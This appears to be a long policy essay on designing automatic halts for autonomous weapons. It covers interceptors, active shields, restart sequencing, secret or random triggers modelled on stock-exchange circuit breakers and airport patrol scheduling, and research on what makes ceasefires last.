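The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. When they look the same, a state that arms only for protection can still seem to be preparing an attack. A halt that keeps defences running needs this distinction more than most agreements do, because software must apply it in seconds.

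The distinction can fail even when the weapon is purely defensive. Good interceptors make it safer for a force to attack, because they reduce the threat of retaliation. In the earlier salvo example, the side that broke the halt could stop every shot the survivors fired back. Leaving defences running protects the side that breaks a halt as well as the side it attacks, and the side with better interceptors gains more from breaking it.

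**Some air-defence missiles can also hit ground targets.** Russia has fired S-300 missiles, which were designed to shoot down aircraft, at ground targets in Ukraine. A halt that exempted all air-defence missiles would have allowed these attacks. The halt would have to regulate how each side uses the missiles, for example by allowing a launch only when radar shows a weapon heading for a protected area.

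An opponent cannot see whether the software contains this rule. The owner may also rely on a promise rather than a physical limit, since Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The opponent could eventually infer the missile's purpose from its path, but at 1,000 metres a second the missile would reach a town 60 kilometres away in a minute.

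Range is a simpler test. A gun that can reach only a couple of kilometres cannot hit that town, wherever its operator points it. A halt could leave short-range defences fully automatic and put stricter conditions on long-range ones, or require each side to keep the long-range ones well back from the border. Either restriction would weaken missile defence, because long-range interceptors protect a larger area and get more chances to stop a missile.

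**A strike on the launcher.** Suppose a truck breaks the halt by firing six rockets at a base every ten minutes, and the base has 40 interceptors and uses one for each rocket. The first six salvoes use up 36 interceptors, so when the seventh arrives, an hour after the first, two rockets get through. Destroying the truck would clearly be defensive, and over a long halt it may be the only defence that works.

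The truck's owner will see missiles crossing the border towards one of its vehicles. If its software has the same exception, it will strike the launcher that fired them, and the two sides will be in the exchange of fire that the halt was supposed to stop. The first missiles may also miss the truck, because mobile launchers move after firing, and they may hit a bus that has taken its place.

During a five-minute halt, the base can rely on its interceptors, so it does not need automatic counter-fire. During an hour-long halt, an officer has time to confirm where the rockets came from and order a strike. Automatic counter-fire is hardest to give up when the first salvo is big enough to overwhelm the defence, but hitting the launcher will not stop rockets that are already in the air.

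Suppose malicious code that takes instructions from a server abroad has infected the software that controls a country's interceptors. The country's engineers can disconnect the infected machines and reload clean copies of the software without touching anyone else's network. Or they can conduct a defensive cyber operation on a foreign network by breaking into the server and shutting it down, which might protect every infected machine at once.

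When defenders break into a server to disable it, its owner cannot easily tell this from an attack, because the same access would let them steal from it or prepare a later strike. The owner may also be a company in a neutral country that is unaware of the code running on its server. A halt could allow defensive work on a country's own networks and require a senior official to approve anything beyond them. Approval could come too late to stop an attack lasting a few seconds, but clean backups and disconnected spares would help without any action abroad. The Pentagon's autonomy directive does not cover this case because it excludes cyber capabilities.

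### Active shields and automatic degradation

If people cannot tell whether a weapon is for defence or attack by looking at it, designers might build the difference into it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses two ways of doing this. The paper addresses the broader problem of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that powerful AI would let it threaten their survival.

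Active shields, an idea from a 1987 work by Drexler, are weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use. A weapon that could fire only in response to an attack could not carry out a first strike. Even an imperfect constraint would give a rival less to fear if a defensive shot would probably work and a first strike would probably fail. The locks that states put on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they prevent a launch by an unauthorised person, not by the military as a whole.

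Patell and Guest set demanding conditions. Rivals would have to be confident that the constraints were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the owner was not building replacements without them. Active shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since otherwise a country could attack with its other weapons. A halt that applied to drones but not crewed tanks would have the same weakness.

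The lock must also resist deception from both sides. The owner might fake signs of an attack to unlock the weapon for a first strike. An enemy might hide a real attack so that the weapon stayed locked while the enemy's missiles arrived. Each side would also have a reason to argue for conditions for unlocking that it secretly knew how to fake.

They consider a geofence, which disables a weapon outside a set area, a narrower and more promising constraint than a ban on first strikes. A geofence only requires determining where the weapon is, while the ban requires determining who started the fighting. That makes the geofence a much simpler design problem, although an opponent might still fake the location signal. During a halt, a geofence could keep drones on their own side of a line and leave them free to dodge or land.

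Automatic degradation punishes an attack instead of preventing it. If credible evidence showed that a state had struck first, the system would lock or destroy some of that state's important assets, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint about a serious violation would bring UN sanctions back automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

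That comparison raises the question of whether anyone should be able to stop the punishment. An override would protect a state from a disastrous false alarm, but a powerful state might use it to escape the penalty. A state could also build new weapons outside the system. The heavier the penalty, the more certain a state would want to be that its enemy could not fake the evidence.

An enemy has to hide a real attack to fool an active shield, perhaps by jamming, but has to fake an attack to fool a degradation system. Faking one may be harder if the system accepts only authenticated messages. With radar and other physical sensors, however, Patell and Guest suggest that faking an attack may be easier than completely hiding a real one. An enemy that succeeded in faking one would have disarmed a country that kept its word, which is much more damaging than an ordinary provoked halt.

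They call both ideas speculative and far outside what national-security officials now consider. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and far from obvious that it should. A milder version might suit a halt better. A side that attacked during the halt could lose its attack functions for an extra hour but keep its interceptors, so that a falsely accused side could still defend itself. But an army that planned to break the halt would be unlikely to install the penalty honestly, and the other side would have trouble checking whether it had.

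### Partial halts

A halt can end an escalation without stopping every attack. Suppose each attack provokes an average of 1.2 attacks in reply. One attack leads to 1.2, then 1.44, and the tenth round of replies contains about six. If both sides halve their replies, they can still respond to attacks, but each attack provokes an average of only 0.6 more, and the exchange dies out after an average of 2.5 attacks, including the first.

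A partial halt shrinks the fighting only if it cuts replies enough that each attack provokes, on average, fewer than one more. If each attack provoked three more, halving the replies would still leave 1.5, and the fighting would keep growing. Both sides would need to cut their replies by more than two-thirds. Nobody has measured how many further attacks each attack provokes between autonomous forces, and the number would change as weapons ran out or commanders stepped in, so a partial halt would need a fallback to a full stop on attacks.

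Defences that stay on during a halt can increase the number of missiles fired. Suppose a force fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and the other side's software mistakes 5 per cent of interceptors for an attack and fires two missiles in response to each. Each missile then leads to an average of 2 × 0.05 × 2, or 0.2, more missiles, and the exchange soon ends. If the software mistakes 30 per cent of interceptors for an attack, each missile leads to an average of 1.2 more and the exchange grows, even though one side is only defending itself.

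A ban on automatic counter-fire breaks this chain, since a mistaken force is then not allowed to fire back. The ban works only if the same mistake does not also end the halt. The software could require more evidence to resume attacks than to fire an interceptor, because wrongly resuming attacks could lead to war, while firing an interceptor by mistake only wastes a missile. The escalation metric should also exclude interceptor launches, or a successful defence would count as more fighting and prolong the halt.

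### Bringing a force back

A halt that keeps defences running may still have to stop some interceptors, because the fault could be in the defences themselves. For the Patriots in 2003, a narrower restriction than putting every launcher on standby would have been to require permission to fire at suspected anti-radiation missiles, while leaving crews free to fire at ballistic missiles. This might have saved the Tornado but not the F-18, because the false target in the F-18 case was a ballistic missile.

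Each function should also have its own restart command, so that an order to ready the launchers does not let them fire. Before the F-18 was lost, an order to ready them also allowed them to fire. The Department of Defense directive already calls for clear procedures to switch a system's functions on and off.

A force could sensibly restore its sensors and communications first, then the equipment that tells friends from enemies, and then its interceptors. Restoring interceptors before identification would repeat the conditions in which the Tornado was lost. Movement could follow, and attacks would resume last, on a human order. An opponent that knew this sequence would know when the force was weakest, so the early steps should be quick. CNAS notes that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system can switch quickly from automatic operation back to human control, so operators could supervise the interceptors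 from the moment they were restored.

Designers must also choose whether the interceptors restart together or in groups. Suppose the ten defenders in the earlier salvo example each need a minute to reload their software. If all ten reload together, the force has no defence for one minute. If they reload two at a time, the force keeps 80 per cent of its defence, but reloading takes five minutes.

| Restart plan | Time below full strength | Units lost to 20 accurate shots | Units lost to 30 accurate shots |
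|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 minute | 10 | 10 |
| Two at a time | 5 minutes | 0 | 10 |
| One at a time | 10 minutes | 0 | 7.5 |

With full defences, the force would lose no units to an attack of 20 shots and five to an attack of 30. A staggered restart protects every unit against the smaller attack. Against the larger one, restarting units two at a time loses as many as restarting them all together, and gives the enemy five times as long to attack. A staggered restart is therefore best for a force with interceptors to spare. A force already close to its limit might do better to restart everything quickly, provided that the enemy cannot predict the minute of the restart.

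The attack functions raise a different problem, since either side would gain if its own restarted first. A shared clock could restart them together, but both forces would then be ready to fire at once, under the same rules that caused the escalation. The functions could instead restart under a lower limit, such as one reply for each confirmed attack, and with weapons tight, which means firing only at targets identified as hostile. Commanders could raise the limit once they knew why the halt began.

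## Would secret or random triggers stop the gaming?

Each of the three exploits is easier for an opponent that can predict the halt, so designers could hide some part of the halt or leave it to chance. A secret threshold is a fixed number that the designers never disclose. A random threshold is a new number that the software draws each time, so even the designers cannot predict it. A random duration hides only when the halt will end. Designers could also measure a different quantity, such as how fast the fighting is growing instead of how much of it there is. This may be harder to exploit, although it hides nothing.

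| Device | Strike during a halt | Provoked halt | Pre-halt rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret threshold | Harder to launch in advance | Still works, because the opponent can escalate until the halt begins | Harder to time |
| Random threshold | Harder to launch in advance | Works, but at an unpredictable cost | No final minute to rush in |
| Random duration | Riskier if the strike needs most of the halt | Little effect | Little effect |
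| Different quantity | No direct effect | Harder if the quantity is expensive to change | Weaker if rushing barely changes the quantity |

### Hiding the number

Secrecy works fairly well against an opponent that wants to stay just below the trigger. Suppose a halt begins when attacks reach 15 a minute. An opponent that knows this can launch 14 a minute all day without causing a halt. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 11 to 20, launching 14 a minute has a 40 per cent chance of causing a halt, and it must drop to 10 to be sure of avoiding one.

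A random trigger does very little against an opponent that wants the force to halt. The opponent increases its rate of attack until the force stops, which takes 15.5 attacks a minute on average and never more than 20. It has to keep its follow-up strike ready for longer, however, because it cannot tell exactly when the halt will begin.

An opponent can also find a fixed threshold by trial and error. If it knows the threshold is between 11 and 20 attacks a minute, it might start a skirmish with 15. If a halt begins, the threshold is between 11 and 15, and if not, it is between 16 and 20. Each test roughly halves the possibilities, so four tests are always enough. Ordinary clashes also narrow the range, since one that reaches 17 attacks a minute without a halt rules out every threshold up to 17. A real metric would combine several measurements, and the two sides' sensors would count differently,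 so the opponent would probably learn only the rough level, which is enough to provoke a halt.

Both sides' software must contain the threshold that triggers a shared halt, so neither side can easily keep it secret from the other. A secret threshold is more practical for a halt that binds only one side, which is the kind easiest to exploit.

### Leaving the start to chance

The software could instead decide at random, each minute that the fighting stays above a danger level, whether to halt. With the 5 per cent chance per minute from the earlier rush example, about 60 per cent of clashes would run for ten minutes without a halt. The average wait would be 20 minutes, and nearly one clash in 20 would last at least an hour.

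With these draws, a halt does not become more likely as time passes. After 15 minutes without one, the average remaining wait is still 20 minutes. With a known fixed threshold, commanders who see attacks climb from 12 to 14 a minute know that they are almost out of time. Random draws remove that last-minute pressure, although in the rush example the commander who needed 15 minutes to prepare still did better by attacking at once.

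The draws may also make provoking a halt not worthwhile. In the earlier example, a halt saved the opponent 5 units. If the opponent loses 1 unit for each minute it keeps the fighting above the danger level, it gives up 1 unit for a 5 per cent chance of saving 5, an expected saving of only 0.25. But the low chance that makes provocation a losing choice also lets accidental escalations continue. The average wait for a halt is 20 minutes, far too long to stop a flash war that takes one minute. Drawing every second would cut the average wait to 20 seconds, but it would cut the opponent's average loss while waiting for a halt by the same factor.

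### How exchanges use secrecy and chance

European exchanges have tried both secret and random triggers. On Xetra, the main electronic market in Frankfurt, an auction briefly replaces normal trading if the next trade would fall outside a set price range. For a long time, Xetra did not publish these ranges for ordinary shares. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Release 14.0 Final Release Notes*, from August 2025, announced that Xetra would start publishing them, although the smaller Börse Frankfurt market would not. The company gave no reason, so the change does not prove that secrecy had failed.

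The interruptions seem to have been useful while the ranges were unpublished. Zimmermann (2014), in *Price Discovery in European Volatility Interruptions*, studied about 1,800 of them on Xetra from 2009 to 2012 and found that they resolved an average of 36 per cent of the uncertainty about the price. This does not show whether published ranges would have worked better or worse. Clapham found no magnet effect with either published or unpublished ranges.

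Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found no clear evidence that disclosing the details of circuit breakers makes markets more or less stable. They suggest that known thresholds may have helped cause the rush to sell in China in January 2016. But they also warn that traders who do not know how long a halt will last may be less willing to offer to buy or sell, which could make prices swing more.

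In April 2025 ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, proposed rules that would require exchanges to publish the minimum length of a trading halt and the reference price behind it. The draft does not expressly require them to publish the price move that triggers a halt. ESMA also dropped a plan to make exchanges publish yearly information on how often their circuit breakers had tripped, after some respondents warned that detailed figures could help manipulators. A separate draft rule would require exchanges to publish their policy on limiting how many orders a trader may send per second, but would let them keep the number itself secret.

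Xetra also generally ends an interruption at a random moment after a minimum time, but staff must end it by hand if the price is still far outside the range, according to Deutsche Börse's *Volatility Interruption during Continuous Trading*. The minimum is 120 seconds, according to Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms*. A random ending makes it risky to move the expected auction price with a large order and then cancel the order just before the auction closes.

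A military halt with a random ending would make it harder for either side to time an attack for the exact second when fighting resumes. It would also change which strikes fit inside the halt. For example, a halt that ends at a random moment between two and eight minutes lasts five minutes on average. A strike that needs four minutes always fits into a fixed five-minute halt but fits into the random one only two-thirds of the time. A strike that needs six minutes never fits into the fixed halt but has a one-in-three chance of fitting into the random one. Random duration is therefore a poor choice if the most dangerous attack takes slightly longer than the fixed halt.

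### Measuring something else

A trader watching a share fall towards a price limit can see exactly how much further it has to go. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which such a limit produces a magnet effect. When the price limit is replaced with one based on volatility, meaning how sharply the price moves up and down, the prospect of a halt still raises volatility, but by less.

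A likely reason is that trading no longer stops at a particular price. A share can drift down by 7 per cent over an afternoon without a halt, so its owners have less reason to rush to sell when it has fallen by 6. If enough people sold at once, however, volatility would rise and the new trigger could still set off a run. The result also comes from theory and simulation. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that the simulations used hypothetical prices, though the modellers calibrated them to recent markets.

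A limit on how fast the fighting grows would miss a patient attacker, who could already evade Brown, Gould and Hamilton's metric. Suppose a halt begins if attacks double within five minutes. An army that increases its attacks by 10 per cent every five minutes will never trigger it, yet after two hours it will be attacking almost ten times as often as at the start.

Xetra uses two price ranges to catch both sudden and slow changes. A narrow range follows the most recent price and catches sudden jumps. A wider one stays fixed around the last regular auction price and catches gradual changes. A military halt could likewise combine a limit on how fast attacks increase with a ceiling on their total number. The ceiling would eventually stop an attacker who escalates slowly, but the attacker could also rush towards it or stay just below it.

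### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police have a similar problem when they have too few officers to guard every entrance. In a simple inspection game, one patrol can guard either of two gates. An attacker gains 6 from attacking gate A or 3 from attacking gate B if that gate is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded.

| How often the patrol guards A | Average gain from attacking A | Average gain from attacking B | Attacker's best result |
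|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half the time | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of the time | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A fair coin toss is no better than guarding A permanently. The best patrol favours the more valuable gate just enough to make both gates equally attractive to the attacker. Even if the attacker knows these odds, it cannot gain more than 2 on average. If it finds out where the patrol is today, its average gain rises to 4. The police therefore need to hide only the result of each draw.

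The ARMOR software has used this idea at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. The airport has six inbound roads and too few officers to staff checkpoints on all of them at all times, according to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. ARMOR also schedules dog patrols in the airport's eight terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The police estimate how much damage an attack on each target would do and how likely they are to catch the attacker. ARMOR then calculates the odds that leave the police best off, assuming that attackers can watch the patrols long enough to learn those odds and will choose their best response. It uses the odds to draw a random schedule. With three possible pairs of checkpoints, for instance, it might choose the most valuable pair 70 per cent of the time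 and each of the others 15 per cent of the time.

Committing to odds that the other side can observe may even be an advantage. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, one player scores 2 if both players choose at the same time. If that player instead commits in advance to choosing between its two options with equal probability, the other player's best reply changes, and the first player scores 3.5 on average.

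In their model of the airport, three dog patrols on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. The comparison assumes that the police's estimates are right and that attackers choose their best target. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory tests in which people earned money by stealing treasure from simulated pirates. The pirates lost less when they guarded their treasure with ARMOR's odds than with equal odds, whether or not the players could observe how they guarded it.

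The evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues, who include several of ARMOR's designers, call these figures encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons the old schedule would have found, and people who carry guns to an airport are not necessarily planning an attack. The police had also received a larger budget and started running several checkpoints a day instead of one. And nobody could count the attackers who saw the patrols and stayed away.

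A halted force could use this method to restart its air defences in stages. It could draw the order at random, giving the batteries protecting its most valuable bases a higher chance of restarting early. An enemy that knew the odds would still have to guess which bases were exposed, unless it could detect which radars were already on.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping the threshold secret removes a benefit of the halt in accidental escalations, which are the main reason for having a halt. If two governments have drifted into a clash that neither wants, their commanders may slow down when they see a halt approaching, but they cannot see it approaching if the threshold is secret.

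Secrecy also weakens deterrence. In the patrol example, suppose an attacker who meets the patrol loses 6, and the patrol guards A 60 per cent of the time. Attacking A now loses 1.2 on average and attacking B loses 0.6, so a sensible attacker who knows these odds won't attack. An attacker who wrongly believes the patrol never leaves A will attack B. Experts cited by Taylor and colleagues thought ARMOR's visibility helped deter attacks, and television and newspapers covered the system widely. A hidden halt might still deter an opponent that dislikes uncertainty, but only if the opponent knows the halt exists.

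When drones stop mid-battle for no visible reason, their own commanders may suspect a fault or a cyber attack and override the halt. The enemy may suspect a trap. A public signal at the start of each halt would help if both sides could verify its source.

Random triggers are especially difficult to put into an agreement. If each side makes its own draw every minute, with a 5 per cent chance of a halt, both will draw a halt in the same minute only about once in 400 minutes. In more than 97 per cent of cases, one side will stop first and the other will fight on for an average of another 20 minutes. The side that has stopped cannot tell whether its opponent has not yet drawn a halt or is cheating. To avoid this, both sides would have to use the same draw.

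### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

The two sides could agree on public odds of a pause, raise those odds as the fighting intensifies, and keep only the result of the next draw secret. The numbers below are invented.

| Attacks per minute | Chance of a halt each minute | Average wait | Chance of no halt in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 5 per cent | 20 minutes | 60 per cent |
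| 20 to 39 | 20 per cent | 5 minutes | 11 per cent |
| 40 or more | 50 per cent | 2 minutes | 0.1 per cent |

Commanders would know that further escalation made a halt more likely, and could back off. Nobody could stay just below a trigger, because every level from 10 attacks upwards would carry some risk of a halt. An opponent that wanted a halt could still get one quickly by launching 40 attacks a minute, and could use the table to help work out how many attacks it would need on average.

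Neither side should control the draw. For each draw, both sides could pick a random whole number from 1 to 20, combine it with enough random data to prevent guessing, and exchange digital fingerprints of the results. They would then reveal their numbers and add them. If the total were divisible by 20, a halt would start, which would happen on average once in 20 draws. The fingerprints would stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

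But whoever reveals last can work out the result first and refuse to reveal. If silence means no halt, that side can block a halt. If silence means a halt, it can cause one that the result didn't call for, and so can anyone who jams the link. Instead, a neutral organisation could broadcast a new random number every second, and both forces could apply the same rule to it. Jamming would still be a problem, and both governments would have to trust the organisation not to give the other side the numbers in advance.

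With either method, investigators could check afterwards whether a particular draw should have started a halt, but it would be harder to establish whether the fighting had been intense enough for the draw to count. If one side's sensors recorded nine attacks in a minute and the other's recorded ten, the same draw would halt only one of them.

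## Which ceasefire terms make truces last?

Armies have long accused each other of breaking truces, and negotiators have tried buffer zones, foreign monitors and joint committees of officers to keep these disputes from restarting wars. Political scientists have compared the results across many truces, and their findings may show what an automatic halt needs besides a starting condition and a time limit.

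### Truces between states

*Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003) examines whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts after a war between states. Sceptics argue that agreements merely reflect how likely the war was to resume anyway. To test this, Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that fighting will resume at each point in a truce, given that the truce has held until then.

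Small changes in that risk add up over several years. Suppose an ordinary truce has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year. About 59 per cent of truces would then last five years, and if a buffer zone halved the annual risk, about 77 per cent would. The method can also include truces that were still holding when the study ended, even though their final length was unknown.

Fortna found that stronger agreements make peace last longer. The terms that helped included peacekeepers, demilitarised zones where neither side may keep forces, joint commissions where representatives of both sides settle disputes, and explicit guarantees from an outside power that it will act against a side that breaks the truce.

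In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) reviewed this and other research on wars between states for RAND, an American research organisation. They reach the same conclusion about demilitarised zones and say joint commissions appear to be the most useful way to resolve disputes. They also report that peace lasts longer when a third party monitors the truce, and that it may last longer after formal agreements than informal ones. They are less sure about guarantees because very few past cases are available to compare. Fortna was one of the report's reviewers, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of her findings.

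Mutual inspections, site visits and aerial surveillance have more support than limits on weapons, which are not among the terms that Fortna singles out or the lessons that Charap and colleagues draw from past wars. Negotiators still like arms limits. GCSP's *Drawing a line* (2025), a set of proposals for Ukraine from a Geneva policy centre, recommends zones with limits on heavy weapons alongside a buffer zone.

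The Minsk agreements in eastern Ukraine lacked much of what this research recommends. According to Charap and colleagues, they did not give coordinates for the security zone or set out clearly how the two sides should withdraw heavy weapons. The international monitors had no authority to assign responsibility for violations, and the agreements provided no penalties. Even with better coordinates, the agreements might have failed, because they did little about the security concerns behind Russia's intervention and so left Moscow with little reason to comply.

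### Truces that outsiders force

Werner and Yuen (2005) base an objection to Fortna's approach on that last possibility. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, they accept that monitors and penalties can help two governments that both want peace but fear being cheated. They argue that these measures will often be inadequate if one government thinks it could get better terms by fighting again.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a truce gives one of them 40. If the war resumes, that state expects to win territory worth 60 but suffer losses worth 10, so fighting is worth 50 to it. A demilitarised zone that adds 5 to those losses reduces this to 45, which is still more than the 40 it gets under the truce. If the truce gave it 52, no zone would be needed to restrain that state.

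Suppose an outside power threatens to withdraw aid worth 15 if the fighting resumes. War is then worth only 35 to the state, so it accepts its 40. But it will attack once it stops believing the threat. Werner and Yuen call truces produced by such pressure "unnatural", and found that they were significantly more likely to fail. They also found that truces lasted longer after wars with consistent battle results. If one side has won most of the battles, both sides have a fair idea of how further fighting would go.

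Two later works refine this finding. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2020) compared the effects of diplomatic, economic and military pressure on truces that began between 1914 and 2001. Truces under diplomatic pressure tended to break down, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and truces under military pressure lasted longer. A possible reason is that military pressure is a greater burden on the outsider, which gives the two sides more reason to expect it to continue. According to *Words of War*, a book about wartime negotiations, talks led by outsiders were much weaker predictors of the end of a war than talks that the warring sides started themselves. However, governments probably ask for talks when they are already inclined to stop fighting.

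Fortna disagrees with Werner and Yuen mainly about how much enforcement can do. Enforcement works only if it makes an attacker lose more than the attacker expects to gain. In the example, a zone that added 12 to the attacker's losses would keep the peace despite the bad terms.

Current plans for Ukraine face both problems. Charap and colleagues want detailed enforcement, and advise negotiators to discuss the wider political questions at the same time. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, focuses more on the terms. It thinks President Vladimir Putin must be able to show Russians that a ceasefire has met his basic demands, including that Ukraine never join NATO. Because he insists on these demands, it considers a lasting truce a distant possibility. It also warns that a rushed or badly designed ceasefire could make a permanent settlement harder to reach.

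### Truces in civil wars

Wars between states are rare, so researchers have few to compare, but civil wars have produced far more truces. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 of them, from 109 conflicts in 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. They include one-sided promises, purely verbal deals and detailed written agreements. The dataset records who took part in each truce, its type, purpose and area, and when it ended. Earlier research consisted mostly of case studies and practical guides, according to their companion article, *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict* (2022).

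In nearly 70 per cent of the cases, the parties gave a peaceful end to the conflict as a main purpose, but few backed this up with much detail. Sixty-eight per cent of the truces were never formally written down, according to New York Times reporting quoted in *Ceasing Fire* (2025), and about 70 per cent had no provisions for monitoring or verification.

Humanitarian truces, such as those to let in aid, were the most likely to lead quickly back to violence. They may still have served their purpose, since a two-day pause is long enough to deliver food. Among the truces that failed, most lasted between 65 and 193 days.

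Ceasefires seem to do better than their reputation suggests. About half of the ceasefires studied ended successfully, for example with a peace agreement, or were still in force when the study ended, according to The Economist's *What Israel and Hamas can learn from past ceasefires* (2025). A third failed, and the rest never started or left too little information to judge. But a truce from December 2020 counts as still in force even if it collapsed a month later. Fighting can also resume after a truce that counts as a success. More than a fifth of the truces involving Israel met their objectives or gave way to a new agreement, yet fighting broke out again.

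Comparisons of written terms come mainly from another collection, the PA-X database of peace agreements. Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher used it to study written civil-war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019, and measured success by whether people stopped dying in the conflict. PeaceRep's *PA-X Data featured in new analysis of ceasefire design and effectiveness* describes the three classes they used. A cessation of hostilities only stops the fighting. A preliminary ceasefire adds some way of checking or enforcing compliance. A definitive ceasefire deals with the political dispute and sends fighters home.

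Definitive ceasefires suspended violence the longest, followed by preliminary ones. Means of enforcing compliance helped and political terms helped more, which fits both sides of the earlier argument. Peacekeeping had a clear effect in Fortna's study but not in several versions of Clayton and Sticher's model. Peacekeeping may work less well in civil wars, or the UN may send peacekeepers to the civil wars where peace is least secure.

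Governments still blur these classes. When President Trump met European leaders in August 2025, he spoke of stopping the killing in Ukraine, while they spoke of a ceasefire as the first step towards a settlement. According to *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements* (2025), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Trump probably meant only a cessation of hostilities, while the Europeans meant an agreement with timelines, monitoring and verification.

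A truce can also do little to reduce some kinds of violence. Researchers compared monthly violence around 191 ceasefires in the civil-war dataset. Battles between governments and rebels fell by 27.8 per cent, but fighting among non-state groups fell by only 8.8 per cent and attacks on civilians by only 6.5 per cent. The researchers found only limited evidence that violence declined overall.

### Do strong terms only look effective?

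Truces with monitors and buffer zones may differ from other truces in ways that also affect how long they last, because ceasefire terms aren't assigned at random. Comparing the two groups could therefore understate or overstate how much these terms help.

Suppose 50 truces follow easy wars and 50 follow hard ones. Of the truces after easy wars, 80 per cent last, compared with 40 per cent of those after hard wars. Buffer zones make no difference in either group. If negotiators create zones in 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones, 48 per cent of the truces with zones will last, compared with 72 per cent of those without, so the zones will seem to cause war. If negotiators instead create zones in 40 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones, the percentages swap and the zones will seem to keep the peace.

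The first pattern could occur because states put more effort into a truce when they expect it to break. The second could occur because governments that plan to attack again refuse to let in inspectors. Ceasefires are also more likely when violence is intense and, as Clayton and colleagues also found, during mediation, so they are not a random sample of moments in a war.

| Study | Truces covered | How it tries to allow for differences | What could still mislead |
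|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna | After wars between states | Controls for how decisive and costly the war was and how strong each side was | How much each side wanted peace |
| Werner and Yuen | After wars between states | Takes account of battle results and outside pressure | Outsiders may step in where peace is least likely |
| Pechenkina | Begun 1914–2001 | Compares similar truces with and without pressure | Differences that nobody recorded |
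| Clayton and Sticher | Written, in civil wars, 1990–2019 | Controls for the kind of dispute, the number of opponents and peacekeeping | Sides may sign definitive ceasefires when they are already close to peace |

States usually work harder to keep the peace after wars where it is hardest to keep. If so, Fortna's controls for that difficulty matter a great deal, and any difficulty they miss would probably make strong terms look less effective than they are. This is the best reason to believe that the terms themselves help truces last.

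But a government's willingness to stop is hard to measure and could bias the results the other way. According to the Kroc Institute's *Nathan and Sethi publish article in International Studies Review*, Laurie Nathan and Ajay Sethi drew on the views of ceasefire practitioners to list three things that affect the risk of failure: how well the ceasefire's design reduces and manages risk, how satisfied the parties are with that design, and how much they want to end the conflict through negotiation. A researcher can read the design in the text of an agreement, but has to infer the other two from what the parties say and do.

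The effect of monitoring is particularly hard to judge. Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) says it may be crucial, but that truces and monitoring methods vary so much that general lessons about what works are hard to draw.

Automatic halts would have the same problem. Two cautious states might sign a treaty on halts and then never fight, and observers would credit the halt for a peace that came from the states' caution. If instead only bitter rivals wanted halts, even a useful one might fail often.

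### Distance

Fortna argues that good ceasefire terms change incentives, for example by making an attack harder, reduce uncertainty about what the other side intends, and keep accidents from growing into a war. A demilitarised zone helps in all three ways, because an attacker has to cross open ground, the defender gets a warning, and nervous soldiers do not face each other at close range.

A wide buffer zone would give some warning of drones, but much less of missiles. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cross a zone ten kilometres wide, while a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 33 seconds. The zone would have to be 90 kilometres wide to give five minutes' warning of the missile. Charap and colleagues also expect that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than in past wars, and that its width would have to vary because some towns lie next to the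 front.

A halt also starts in the middle of a battle, when the two sides' drones may already be mixed together. If each side's drones flew five kilometres back towards their own territory during a five-minute halt, they would end up at least ten kilometres apart. That distance would give software that had misclassified sunlight as a rocket motor time to check again when the halt ended. But a side that had just fought its way forward would lose the ground its drones were covering, so it might prefer a zone agreed in peacetime.

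Crossing an agreed line is useful evidence of intent. In 1967 Egypt expelled the UN troops who separated its army from Israel's in the Sinai. Lindley, who studied buffer zones, notes that this signalled aggressive intent and helped Israel prepare for war. He thinks even a failing buffer zone can hinder a state that wants to change the borders. But Israel struck first, so the warning did not preserve the peace. If a halt ended automatically whenever a drone crossed the line, one lost drone could restart the fighting.

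### A shared log

Monitors reduce uncertainty by giving both sides an account that neither side wrote. Russia and Ukraine already have plenty of drones and radars, and Charap and colleagues accept that outside monitors would tell them little they could not find out themselves. The researchers compare the monitors' sensors to better binoculars for a referee, who cannot be neutral while relying on what the players report.

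Machines would have to do most of the monitoring. Charap and colleagues calculate that, at the ratio used in past missions, monitoring the 3,300-kilometre line in Ukraine could take about 330,000 peacekeepers. They recommend using satellites, tethered balloons, drones, buoys and fixed ground sensors. A central office would combine the data, using AI to reduce the number of staff it needed. Radars that trace shells back to the gun could show who fired.

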